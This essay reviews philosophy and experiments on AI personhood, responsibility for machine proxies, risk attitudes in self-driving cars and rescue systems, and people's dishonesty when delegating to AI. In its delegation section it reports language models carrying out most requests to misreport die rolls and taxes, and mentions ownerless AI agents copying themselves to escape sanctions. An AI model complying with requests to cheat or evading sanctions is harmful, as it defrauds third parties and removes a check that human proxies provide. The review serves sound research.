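Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies give to things to solve practical problems. They set aside the question of what machines are really like. Societies can assign these rights and responsibilities separately, so an AI system could be sued without having a vote, and could sign contracts without anyone believing that it is conscious.

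They most want to solve the problem of an AI system without an owner. Such a system might earn enough money to pay for its own servers and keep running after its owner dies. Years later, the system or the world around it might have changed so much that it causes serious harm, and it would be unclear whom the victims could sue.

Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is in another country, hidden behind several shell companies. Courts can therefore arrest the ship itself and, if no owner appears to settle the claim, sell it to pay the victims. Similarly, a court could seize an AI system's money or "arrest" its software.

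Leibo and colleagues think that the obvious alternative, requiring every AI system to have a human or corporate sponsor, will not be enough, because sponsors die, hide or argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the system would do. Gervais and Nay, who prefer to attribute a machine's conduct to people, would presumably reply that the law should get better at finding sponsors.

When a machine's owner is hidden, somebody is still responsible but is hard to find, like the person who dropped the chewing gum. Suing the machine may get the victims some money, but it doesn't fill a gap in responsibility, because there wasn't one. If the owner has died, Porter's principle still traces the harm to someone's decision, but nobody is left to answer for it. Personhood for the machine is most useful in this case. It would add nothing for Tom, whose robot has an owner and a maker with known addresses.

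### Sanctions and hiding places

Personhood would help victims only if sanctions worked on machines. According to Leibo and colleagues, a sanction can remove a faulty system from use, correct it, satisfy people's wish for justice, and deter other systems, all without causing suffering. On deterrence, they cite Salib and Goldstein, who argue that an AI system with property has something to lose. Deterrence requires a system that takes possible losses into account when it acts, which an advanced AI agent might do but Tom's robot does not.

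The comparison with ships is only partly reassuring. Arresting a ship works partly because the ship is valuable and its owner wants it back. An ownerless program may have an empty account, and nobody may want its software. Unlike a ship, a program can also copy itself and come back under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a company that goes bankrupt to escape its debts and reopens the next day as a new company. They would make registration a condition of doing business and let the companies that supply the underlying language models refuse service to unregistered or sanctioned agents. These measures might work, but they depend on the suppliers, which people can find and sue.

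The makers of a machine might also use it to avoid responsibility. Donald Gotterbarn, whom Goetze cites, sees blaming computers as a way for people to sidestep their own responsibility. Leibo and colleagues unintentionally show how this could happen. They suggest a digital version of the ancient Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could set aside for a slave to do business with, which limited the owner's liability to the amount in the fund. In their version, AI agents must have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they may cause.

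Suppose the maker of Tom's robot puts €20,000 into such a fund, and Tom's treatment and extra care cost €60,000. If the Roman cap applies, Tom has to pay the other €40,000 himself, although the maker could easily afford it. The arrangement becomes more attractive to the maker as the possible harm grows. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the fund and still letting Tom sue the maker for the rest. The fund would then be a form of insurance, and there would be little reason to call the robot a person.

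### When a machine would be more than a proxy

If a machine could answer for itself, its relationship to the person it acts for would change. To explore this, Porter asks when human proxies share responsibility with the people they represent.

One of Porter's examples comes from a debate between Frances Kamm and Jeff McMahan. A lawyer evicts a poor tenant on behalf of a landlord, knowing that the tenant will become homeless. Kamm holds that the landlord is entirely responsible for the consequences. McMahan objects that the lawyer could have resigned, so acting for a client doesn't make the eviction permissible. Porter sides with McMahan and concludes that a proxy shares responsibility if the proxy knowingly does something wrong while free to refuse, or deliberately goes beyond what the principal has allowed.

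Tom's robot did neither. It didn't know that it was hurting him, couldn't have refused to lift him, and didn't intend to depart from its instructions. To share responsibility, it would have needed its own view of what was right and the ability to act on that view against David's wishes. Such a robot could still be David's proxy when it did as he asked, and Porter thinks that David and the engineers would keep their share of responsibility. But it would no longer be only a proxy, because some of its actions would be its own.

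An ownerless system may continue with a task that somebody once gave it, but it no longer has a principal to act for, so the proxy model doesn't apply to it.

Principals may not want a machine that can answer for itself. Jane's defibrillator was a good proxy for her because it had no opinion about whether she should live. She only needed its switch to be in the right position. A device that could bear responsibility for resuscitating her would also have to be able to refuse her instructions, so Jane, who had already failed to persuade her physician, would have to persuade the device too.

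## Whether the machine should decide for its user or for its maker and the public

Jane's defibrillator treats only her, so her doctors could set it as she wished without changing anyone else's. But a company whose cars all run the same program makes one choice for thousands of people. A setting that seems sensible to each passenger on a single journey may lead to more deaths across the fleet.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses *moral proxy problem* to name the question of whom such a machine should act for. In her terms, a *low-level agent* is the person who would have faced the choice without the machine, such as a car's user or a local official who sends out ambulances. A *high-level agent*, such as a designer or regulator, can set the behaviour of many machines at once. The low-level agent considers one emergency, while the high-level agent considers what happens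 if every machine handles that kind of emergency the same way.

Thoma mostly asks which standpoint designers should take, but the people whose standpoint they take may not be the ones who should answer afterwards. For example, a company could try to program its cars as its customers would want but give those customers no control over the result. Most of the responsibility would then stay with the company.

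Thoma argues that once risk is involved, as it is in most of the choices machines make, it can matter in practice whether a machine decides for its user or for its maker and the public. On this argument, the right response to an emergency can depend on how many other cars face a similar one, even if the cars don't affect one another. The two standpoints may agree where cars do affect one another, as in a traffic jam, because every driver can see the advantage of a coordinated driving style and could agree to let a regulator choose one.

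### Risk aversion

Suppose someone offers you either £100 for certain or a coin toss that pays £300 for heads and nothing for tails. To find the *expected value* of the toss, multiply each outcome by its probability and add the results: 0.5 × £300 + 0.5 × £0 = £150. Many people would still take the £100 because they are risk averse, meaning they accept a lower average to avoid a bad outcome.

*Expected utility theory*, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, can explain this. It replaces pounds with utility, which is usually understood as how much the pounds are worth to you. Each extra pound tends to be worth a little less than the one before. If your utility is the square root of the number of pounds, the certain £100 has a utility of 10 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × √300, or about 8.7, so it is rational to take the £100.

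The explanation doesn't work for things that keep their full value however many you have. Most people think the third life a rescuer saves is worth as much as the first. Someone who would still rather save one person for certain than take a gamble that saves more people on average has what Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion. Engineers usually design machines without it. They write an objective function, which scores outcomes by how well they meet the machine's goals, and program or train the machine to achieve the highest expected score. This makes the machine *risk neutral*, so that a certain score of 1 and a 50% chance of 2 count as equally good.

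Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this. Thoma points to Lara Buchak's alternative, which lets a rational person give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone warrants. You start with the value of the worst outcome and add the possible improvement, multiplied by some function of its probability. A cautious person might square the probability, so that a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%.

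### One rescue, then a hundred

In Thoma's first case, an automated rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The expected numbers of people saved are 1 and 1.5, so a risk-neutral system always chooses the second accident.

Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose the first, even with time to deliberate, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. Squaring the probabilities also favors the first, because 0.25 × 3 is only 0.75, which is less than one certain rescue. For anyone who isn't convinced, Thoma lowers the chance at the second accident to 34%. The expected number of rescues there is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral system would still give up the certain rescue.

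Suppose that a high-level agent must settle a hundred of these choices at once, all the same way, and that the outcomes are independent. Always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if the team succeeds 33 times or less. The probability of that is about 0.04%, the same as getting at most 33 heads in 100 coin tosses. (Thoma gives it as less than 0.5%, which is correct but loose.) Insisting on the safe option seems unreasonably cautious at this scale.

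How quickly this happens depends on the odds. If the chance at the second accident is 34%, there is still a 46% chance of saving fewer than 100 people after a hundred repetitions, so the high-level agent is hardly in a better position than the coordinator. It would take around 27,000 repetitions to reduce that chance to 1%, and a national rescue service might never face that many choices like this.

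In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson observed that refusing a gamble once but accepting a long series of it is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. If you would refuse the last gamble however the earlier ones had turned out, you can strike it from the series. You can then strike the one before it for the same reason, and so on back to the first. Thoma replies that nobody in the rescue case is inconsistent, since the coordinator and the high-level agent are different people with different decisions to make.

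### Changing lanes

In the second case, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Another car carrying two people is coming up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that the person will trip into its path and die. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

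| | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that anyone dies in one encounter | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Number of people who would die | 1 | 2 |
| Expected deaths in one encounter | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Expected deaths in 100,000 independent encounters | 300 | 200 |
| Chance of more than 250 deaths in 100,000 encounters | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Thoma puts the chance of fewer than 250 deaths among the cars that stay in lane at less than 0.1%. The exact figure is about 0.14%, which doesn't affect her argument. A policy of changing lanes has about a one in 10,000 chance of killing more people than a policy of staying.

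Thoma thinks that many human drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people, and that this would again be reasonable risk aversion. This example is less convincing, because staying in lane makes it three times as likely that somebody dies. Changing lanes scores better even on the cautious formula that favoured the certain rescue. Staying scores −1 + 0.997², or about −0.006, and changing scores −2 + 2 × 0.999², or about −0.004. A person would prefer staying only if they gave very small probabilities far more weight than that formula does.

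*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which participants preferred a self-driving car to stay in its lane and brake, whether or not this produced the best result overall. They may have been reluctant to steer towards somebody, which has little to do with risk aversion. The rescue case is therefore the better evidence that the two standpoints conflict.

The conflict also shrinks when one person makes the same choice often. Someone who passes ten cyclists a day makes thousands of such choices a year and has some reason to think about the total. Thoma acknowledges this in a footnote and chose cases that are rare and serious for any one person.

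### When all the machines share a flaw

A hundred rescues turn out so well because good and bad luck largely cancel out. This requires the outcomes to be independent, as Thoma stipulates, but machines running the same software can all fail for the same reason.

Suppose all hundred rescues depend on one traffic model, which is equally likely to be right everywhere or wrong everywhere. Always choosing the second accident then saves 300 people if the model is right, and nobody if it is wrong, because the team never arrives in time. The high-level agent therefore faces the same gamble as the coordinator, with a hundred times as many lives at stake. The average is still 150 people saved, but the chance of doing worse than the safe policy rises from 0.04% to 50%.

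Most flaws would be less extreme. Say that the cars all use the same type of sensor to judge how fast traffic is approaching from behind. There is a 90% chance that the design is sound, in which case a lane change has a 0.05% chance of causing the fatal crash. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault, which raises the figure to 0.55%. The overall chance is the same as before:

0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.55% = 0.1%

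The risk to a single passenger is unchanged. Across 100,000 encounters, there will probably be about 100 deaths, with a one in ten chance of about 1,100. The expected number is still 200, but the chance of more than 250 deaths has risen from 0.7% to 10%. A regulator who preferred the roughly 300 deaths from staying in lane would no longer be obviously unreasonable, assuming that staying in lane doesn't depend on a shared flaw of its own. A large number of encounters is therefore not enough by itself to justify risk neutrality.

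Unlike a driver, the maker can start with a small trial. In the first 10,000 lane changes, a sound sensor would lead to about 5 fatal crashes and a faulty one to about 55. The maker could hardly miss the difference, and could stop after about 110 deaths instead of 1,100. An even smaller trial, or a simulation, might reveal the fault before anyone died. Only high-level agents such as makers and regulators can look for a common flaw in this way, so it seems fair to hold them responsible if they don't.

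### Who can be blamed for the setting

Thoma's cases cause trouble for the popular view that designers, users and others share responsibility. She quotes Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, who write that "with distributed agency comes distributed responsibility". This is easy to accept if there is a setting everyone could defend. But if engineers build cautious machines because individual users would want them, and a hundred more people die as a result, it seems unfair to blame the engineers for the higher death toll. If they build risk-neutral machines, a local coordinator may have to tell a family that the team left a person it could have saved and then saved nobody, and it seems unfair to blame her for a decision she would never have made herself.

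In Thoma's view, anyone who will be held responsible for a choice has some claim to have designers frame it from their standpoint. When those standpoints lead to different settings, designers can't satisfy all of these claims.

This is a problem for the idea that everyone involved shares responsibility for every outcome, but a more modest version of shared responsibility seems to avoid it. The engineers and the regulator chose a policy, and they can defend it with figures for the whole country. The local authority chose to use the system, and people can ask whether it knew how the system picks between accidents and whether it told anyone. Thoma notes that users usually make the final decision to use a machine, though she finds it natural for them to resist blame for programming that makes sense only across many machines. On the modest version, they could resist that blame but would still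 have to explain why they used the machine.

### The case for letting users choose

Thoma's most promising argument for the user's standpoint appeals to liberal neutrality, the idea that the state and other powerful bodies should not impose one answer where reasonable people disagree. One way to respect such disagreement is to leave certain decisions to individuals. These would include how much risk to accept, since people reasonably disagree about that as well as about what matters. *What should AI see?* (2022) reports that a European Commission expert group recommended user choice and forms of consent that go beyond "take-it-or-leave-it", which goes some way in this direction.

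Users are also closer to the harm. The user decides to take the car, may be in danger, and may have to live with the memory of seeing the accident. Many users will feel responsible whatever philosophers conclude, and Thoma thinks it is a considerable burden to feel responsible for a choice one had no influence over. Millar's charge of paternalism in the tunnel case supports letting users decide less than it seems to, because deciding for someone is paternalistic only if the decision was hers to begin with.

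*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a control with which users might choose whose lives the car favours in a crash. The simplest version has three positions: altruistic, which favours people outside the car; impartial; and egoistic, which favours the passengers. Because the outcomes of real crashes are uncertain, the paper also describes a continuous version. The passenger gives her own life a weight between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and takes the course with the lower result.

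Suppose the passenger sets her own weight to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for a pedestrian. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and driving on has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car chooses the lower score and swerves. If the pedestrian's risk of death were 70%, driving on would score 0.28 and the car would drive on, although with equal weights it would still swerve.

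At an extreme setting that gives the passenger's life a weight of 0.99, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk of death, since 0.01 × 1 is less than 0.99 × 0.02. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would excuse this. They want legislators or courts to limit how selfish a setting may be, and would make the manufacturer liable along with the passenger if the knob allowed an illegal choice. Users who choose selfish settings would probably also pay more for insurance.

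Their legal argument for the knob concerns the defence of necessity, which can excuse people who harm others to save themselves from serious danger. A driver who stays on course because swerving would kill her can often invoke it. A programmer who chose the same response in an office was never in danger, so it is doubtful whether the defence applies. If the passenger makes the choice, she may be able to use the defence as a driver would, though she might still have to pay damages.

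The knob is meant to represent the individual user, but its formula multiplies by plain probabilities, which makes the car risk neutral. Users can decide whose life counts for more, but the design fixes their attitude to risk from the high-level standpoint. Thoma argues that if machines are to act for users, they should have adjustable risk settings too. Where designers don't know a user's attitude to risk, she suggests they could adopt the most cautious one that is still reasonable. Few passengers would know how to choose a risk setting, so designers would probably choose for most of them.

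### The case for one setting for everyone

High-level agents, such as designers, can reply that they are the ones making the decision. *'That's just weird'* reports interviews with 46 experts on self-driving vehicles, 16 of whom said that a car's fatal decisions really come from outside the car. Several of them named its designers. A designer who writes one rule for 100,000 encounters knows roughly how many people will die under it. Thoma points out that the designer would have to ignore this to act purely for individual users.

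Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, whom both Thoma and Contissa et al. discuss, argue that a mandatory setting is in the users' own interest. Their argument resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all do so. The following invented figures show one person's yearly chance of dying in traffic, per million.

| | Everyone else's car is impartial | Everyone else's car is selfish |
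| --- | --- | --- |
| Your car is impartial | 20 | 35 |
| Your car is selfish | 15 | 30 |

A selfish setting lowers your own risk by 5, whatever others choose. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is 30 instead of 20. Each person therefore has a selfish reason to vote for a law that forbids selfish settings. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* rejects free choice for the same reason, and predicts that people would program their cars to save their own families.

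This argument depends on the cars affecting one another, so it doesn't apply to Thoma's cases. A law that made every car change lanes would leave the odds in each encounter the same, so a cautious driver would gain nothing from it by her own standards.

The people in danger would gain something, though. Contissa and colleagues imagine a car that can drive on, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. A rule inspired by John Rawls, which protects whoever is worst off, would have the car swerve, because nobody then faces a risk above 60%. But someone who doesn't know which of the four people she will be has a 22.5% chance of dying if the car drives on and a 45% chance if it swerves, so she should want it to drive on.

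The same reasoning applies to the rescue centre. Someone who knows only that she will be one of the four people the team might save has a 25% chance of rescue if it always chooses the first accident, and 37.5% if it always chooses the second. She will either live or die, so even a very cautious person would prefer the higher chance. The spread in the number of rescues matters to the coordinator but not to her. This seems a stronger reason for risk neutrality than the totals are, because it also holds for a single rescue.

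It assumes, however, that nobody knows where they will end up. People who usually travel alone could object that a centre which favours larger accidents will tend to leave them behind. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) accepts a similar limit. It responds to Lin's worry that self-driving cars might save 20,000 people a year and kill 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. The paper argues that the decision should be judged by each person's risk when society makes it. Advising a friend to fly because it is safer than sailing remains good advice even if the plane crashes. But the paper adds that a group whose risk predictably goes up would have a serious complaint.

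The high-level standpoint also has a political drawback. Governments and technology companies would decide matters that millions of people used to decide for themselves, sometimes in ways most of those people would reject even after careful thought. Thoma calls this a significant restructuring of our moral landscape.

### Sharing the cost of bad luck

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose that all users share the cost of crashes. They base this proposal on an argument about *moral luck*, the idea that chance can affect how much blame a person deserves.

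Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin begin with Thomas Nagel's view that a careful driver who kills a child, like the lorry driver in Williams's example, has nothing to reproach himself for. Nagel thinks a driver who was going slightly too fast deserves a little blame if nothing happens and a great deal if a child dies. They reply that no driver is ever entirely without fault, because everyone who uses a car knowingly puts others at risk, often for no important reason. On Nagel's view, every driver's blame would then depend heavily on luck, even the careful driver's, and they find this absurd.

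Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin conclude that users are responsible only for taking the risk, and that all users take roughly the same risk. If a million people use autonomous cars, and fifty crashes a year cost €200,000 each, every user owes €10 a year, perhaps adjusted for distance travelled, including those whose cars crashed. They state explicitly that this responsibility is financial and doesn't make users blameworthy.

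The scheme works best with a single mandatory setting. Users who choose the egoistic setting no longer take the same risk as the others, so charging everyone equally would be unfair. Users also didn't design the car, and a maker that never had to pay for crashes would have less reason to prevent them. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore want makers to keep some liability, particularly for known defects that they leave in place to save money. Thoma adds that making the company responsible would avoid the problem of luck just as well, since the company answers for all its cars at once.

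### Surveys on who should choose

In Robohub's 2014 poll on the tunnel case, which accompanied Millar's essay, 44% of participants said the passenger should decide how the car responds, 33% said lawmakers, and 12% said the manufacturer or designer.

Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) gives respondents' reasons, which resemble the philosophical arguments. Of the reasons for letting passengers decide, 55% concerned their freedom to make life-and-death decisions and 12% concerned passengers being the most affected. People who preferred lawmakers mentioned impartiality (30%), democratic legitimacy (27%) and the need for uniform rules (27%). Those who chose manufacturers mostly cited their expertise, but only about fourteen people did so.

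The poll is weak evidence about the public. Its 113 participants were self-selected readers of a robotics website, and 93 were men. Many had presumably just read Millar's argument for letting users decide. Even in a random sample of that size, the gap between support for passengers and support for lawmakers could easily be due to chance. Participants also answered as the passenger in a single crash, so their answers could not show what people would want for a whole fleet.

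*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) found that the program people wanted in a driverless car depended heavily on whether they imagined a relative as a passenger or a pedestrian. The study asked 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan which of several programs they would want in their own car. In the UK, 23% chose a program that saves the occupants, but this rose to 57% when they were asked to imagine a young relative who would often be a passenger. When the relative would often be a pedestrian, the share choosing to save pedestrians rose from 23% to 50%. Support shifted in the same directions in Japan, where saving pedestrians was already the most popular choice.

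The study asked how likely people were to buy a car if every car had the same program, though not who should choose that program. A program that saves the occupants attracted the most British participants (47%), while one that saves pedestrians attracted the most Japanese participants (60%). Only 23% of the British and 21% of the Japanese were unwilling to buy any of the three cars, so offering a choice of programs might win over nearly four people in five. An earlier American study, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), also found people reluctant to accept government rules that make cars minimise deaths, but it cautions that such attitudes may change.

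Takaguchi and colleagues call the result a "utility paradox" because a rule designed to save the most lives could lead to more deaths by putting people off safer cars. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that human drivers would cause 100 deaths, that each driver accounts for an equal share, and that driverless cars cut the number by 90%. There would be about 58 deaths if 47% of drivers switched, and about 31 if 77% did. Personal settings would have to make driverless cars four and a half times as deadly to cancel out the benefit of more drivers switching.

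That is a strong practical argument for choice, but it rests on survey answers about hypothetical purchases. It is also weaker for driverless taxis, whose passengers don't buy the car, and it may apply only for a time. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that governments could allow personal settings at first and require a common one once most human-driven cars are gone.

### Limits and defaults

Some proposals fall between full user control and a fixed rule. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* argues for mandatory default settings that users can change within limits. Defaults would matter a good deal, because many people don't want to choose. In *Who lives, who dies?* (2019), a survey by the AA, a British motoring organisation, 59% said that a car should put them at risk if the alternatives endangered more lives. But more than a third of drivers preferred not to think about such decisions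 until they happened, by which time the car will already have made them.

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings and argues that cars should have none. This would spare engineers from ranking victims in advance, but a car's design would still determine how closely it passes cyclists. Legislators have also been cautious. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas in Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, an early attempt to regulate such cars.

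Letting passengers choose within limits seems the most defensible arrangement for cars, because a passenger such as Sarah may accept risks for herself but not for strangers. The rescue coordinator has a weaker claim to choose than Sarah, because the coordinator's own life isn't at stake and most of the people she might save would want her to follow the averages.

Jane's claim is much stronger. Suppose her defibrillator could be set to react to doubtful heart rhythms, which would catch a few more dangerous rhythms but also give her more needless shocks. She could learn from the maker's figures for all its patients how likely each outcome is. But she would bear both the shocks and the danger, so the maker would have no reason to impose on her the setting that works best on average.

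## Whether delegating to a machine changes conduct and blame

Users might act less ethically when they choose a machine's settings than when they act in person, and other people might blame them less for the result. Psychologists and economists have tested both possibilities, mostly with small sums of money or hypothetical accidents.

### Cheating by rule, by example and by goal

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested honesty with die rolls in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The true rolls were worth 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

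The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and each group instructed it in a different way.

| How the group reported | What participants did | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In person | Entered each number themselves | About 95% |
| By rule | Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
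| By example | Chose honest, partly inflated or all-six sample reports to train the program | About 50% |
| By goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, one group again reported the rolls themselves, but the other three could choose whether to use the program. About half the people in those three groups used it, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

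Köbis and colleagues counted only the "maximize accuracy" end of the dial as honest, so someone who set it at random would have been counted as cheating at six of the seven settings, or 86% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. But participants were probably not choosing at random, because the result held when the researchers compared the size of the inflated reports instead. In a later experiment with the same dial, 31% of participants chose the profit end and 11% the accuracy end, whereas random choices would have put about 14% at each.

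Cheating in these experiments cost only the researchers, at most 25 cents per participant. The experiments show that the way people give instructions changes behaviour, but they do not show how often people would cheat a neighbour or an employer.

### Why a vague instruction is tempting

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves, or have others see them, as dishonest, which leads them to give up some of the profit they could make by cheating. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows two, report six" has to spell out the lie. If they can turn a dial towards profit instead, they can make money from cheating without explicitly asking for it, because they only state a goal and the program works out which numbers to falsify.

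Instructions in ordinary language can also help people deny responsibility when a machine cheats. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". If the machine cheats, this person profits and can still claim to have told it to do what it thought was right.

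Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested whether people turn the dial toward profit because they don't know what it does. Half of the 788 participants could preview exactly what the program would report at each setting. They used the preview, trying 7.5 settings on average against 2.8 in the other half, but it didn't make them more honest. On the scale from 1 (accuracy) to 7 (profit), the average choice was 4.3 with the preview and 4.1 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

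Relabeling the ends of the dial "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" lowered the average choice from 4.8 to 3.6, and the most common choice switched from the most dishonest setting to the most honest one. Many participants were apparently willing to cheat only when the dial didn't label it as cheating.

A more charitable explanation is that some participants may have thought the researchers allowed them to maximize profit, until the option was relabelled "maximize cheating". Engelmann and colleagues themselves ask what is wrong with maximizing profit in a paid online experiment. But this can't explain everyone's behaviour, because 20% chose the option even under the new label.

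Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in their own words for both human and machine proxies. The writers classified about 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules. There was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a version about taxes, people asked machines to cheat slightly more, wanting 82.9% of their own income declared when the proxy was a machine and 85.0% when it was a human.

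The dial therefore seems to tempt people more than the fact that they are instructing a machine. The researchers never gave anyone a dial for instructing a human, so they can't rule out that vague goals are just as tempting with human proxies. Older evidence suggests they might be. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) summarises an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who divided money through human proxies tended to pick those who would give the least away, and so never had to be stingy themselves.

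### Proxies that refuse

Machines and humans differed much more in how they responded to dishonest requests. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to four language models and to 975 people, who earned extra for following them. In the tax version, 869 people acted as proxies, and 35% of any declared income went to the Red Cross, so cheating reduced the donation.

Across the two tasks, human proxies carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible. The models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task.

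This difference can increase cheating even if nobody asks for more of it. In the die-roll task, about 14% of the instructions for machines asked for full cheating, which is 140 requests per 1,000 principals. Human proxies would carry out between 35 and 56 of those 140 requests, and the models about 133. A principal who switches from a human proxy to a machine may unintentionally remove the safeguard of the human's conscience.

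The researchers tried to restore the safeguard by adding messages, ranging from a general reminder about fairness to a flat ban on misreporting die rolls. Any of these messages mostly stopped GPT-4 from cheating. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly stopped only when the ban came directly after the principal's instruction. To rely on such bans, someone would have to write one for each kind of cheating they could think of.

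All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current models would do. The dial results don't have this problem, because the program behind the dial was a few lines of arithmetic.

### Delegation that makes people more cooperative

Delegation doesn't always make conduct worse. In a collective-risk dilemma, each member of a group decides how much of their money to put into a common fund, and if the fund falls short, everyone may lose what they kept. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025) reports that people who played through a programmed proxy were more likely to contribute and raised their contributions after a failed round. However, imprecise programming kept the groups from succeeding efficiently.

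The two tasks have different incentives. In the die-roll task, the vague setting pays the principal at someone else's expense. In the collective-risk dilemma, the group's success also protects the principal's own money, and planning ahead may help people resist the urge to hold back contributions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still predicts that dishonesty will increase as more people use artificial delegates, because current systems tend to please their users.

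### Handing over a hard choice

People may also delegate to avoid a painful decision when they have no money to gain. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports experiments that offered 5,639 participants a choice between two real donations. The default paid for a mosquito net for one child, and the alternative paid for vitamin A for seven children. Participants could decide themselves or delegate to a proxy, which was an AI or another participant, depending on their group. They delegated significantly more often when the proxy was an AI.

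This is surprising, because surveys generally find that people want humans to make moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech think that people's preferences change when the burden of deciding is their own. Participants rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, especially if the donation was real. They knew almost nothing about the AI, which left them free to believe whatever made delegating seem reasonable. Since delegators never learned the outcome, the experiment can't show whether they would have felt responsible for a bad one.

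Other evidence on felt responsibility is mixed. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman let people involve ChatGPT in dividing $10 with a stranger. Many thought ChatGPT could take on moral responsibility, and those who delegated to it pursued their own interest more. But *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) found that people who made a joint decision about money felt no less responsible or guilty when their partner was a machine than when it was a person.

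### Punishing people who delegate

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether a machine protects the person who delegates to it. At a German university, 149 participants solved picture puzzles. Each then decided whether their own answers or a proxy's should determine another participant's bonus. The proxy was a fellow participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The algorithm made as many mistakes as the people in the room.

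Participants then stated, for every combination of decision and outcome, how much they would add to or subtract from the pay of whoever had made this decision for them, up to €4 either way. The table shows the average amounts in cents.

| | Relied on own answers | Delegated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure, human proxy available | +72.9 | +82.6 |
| Failure, machine proxy available | +85.3 | +129.6 |
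| Success, human proxy available | +202.8 | +209.4 |
| Success, machine proxy available | +237.8 | +270.0 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the machine received 44 cents more than people who had relied on their own answers (p = 0.041). When people had delegated to a human, the difference was 10 cents and not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people avoid punishment.

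The evidence that machines protect people better than human proxies do is weaker than it looks, because Feier and colleagues tested the 44-cent and 10-cent differences separately instead of comparing them with each other. Their p-values imply that the 35-cent gap between the two has a standard error of about 27 cents, so a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Delegating to the machine also earned an extra 32 cents after a success, which wasn't significant either but suggests that participants may simply have liked the decision to use the machine.

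Participants did not exploit any protection that delegating to a machine may have offered. In the machine group, 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Later studies don't settle the matter. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that people were about as kind to partners who had chosen to let a language model decide as to partners for whom the model had taken over at random. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments, using three representative American samples, about judges who follow or reject an algorithm's advice. They found none of the shifts in blame they had predicted. Hüholt and Szech cite an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which observers rewarded delegation less when the proxy was a machine.

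### Blaming the driver and the car

Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied people who share a task with a machine instead of handing it over. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a standby driver meant to correct mistakes, and each could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

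If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If both did, they blamed the human more. The size of the difference varied greatly across the five experiments:

- It was about 17 points in each of the first two.
- It was about 4 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.
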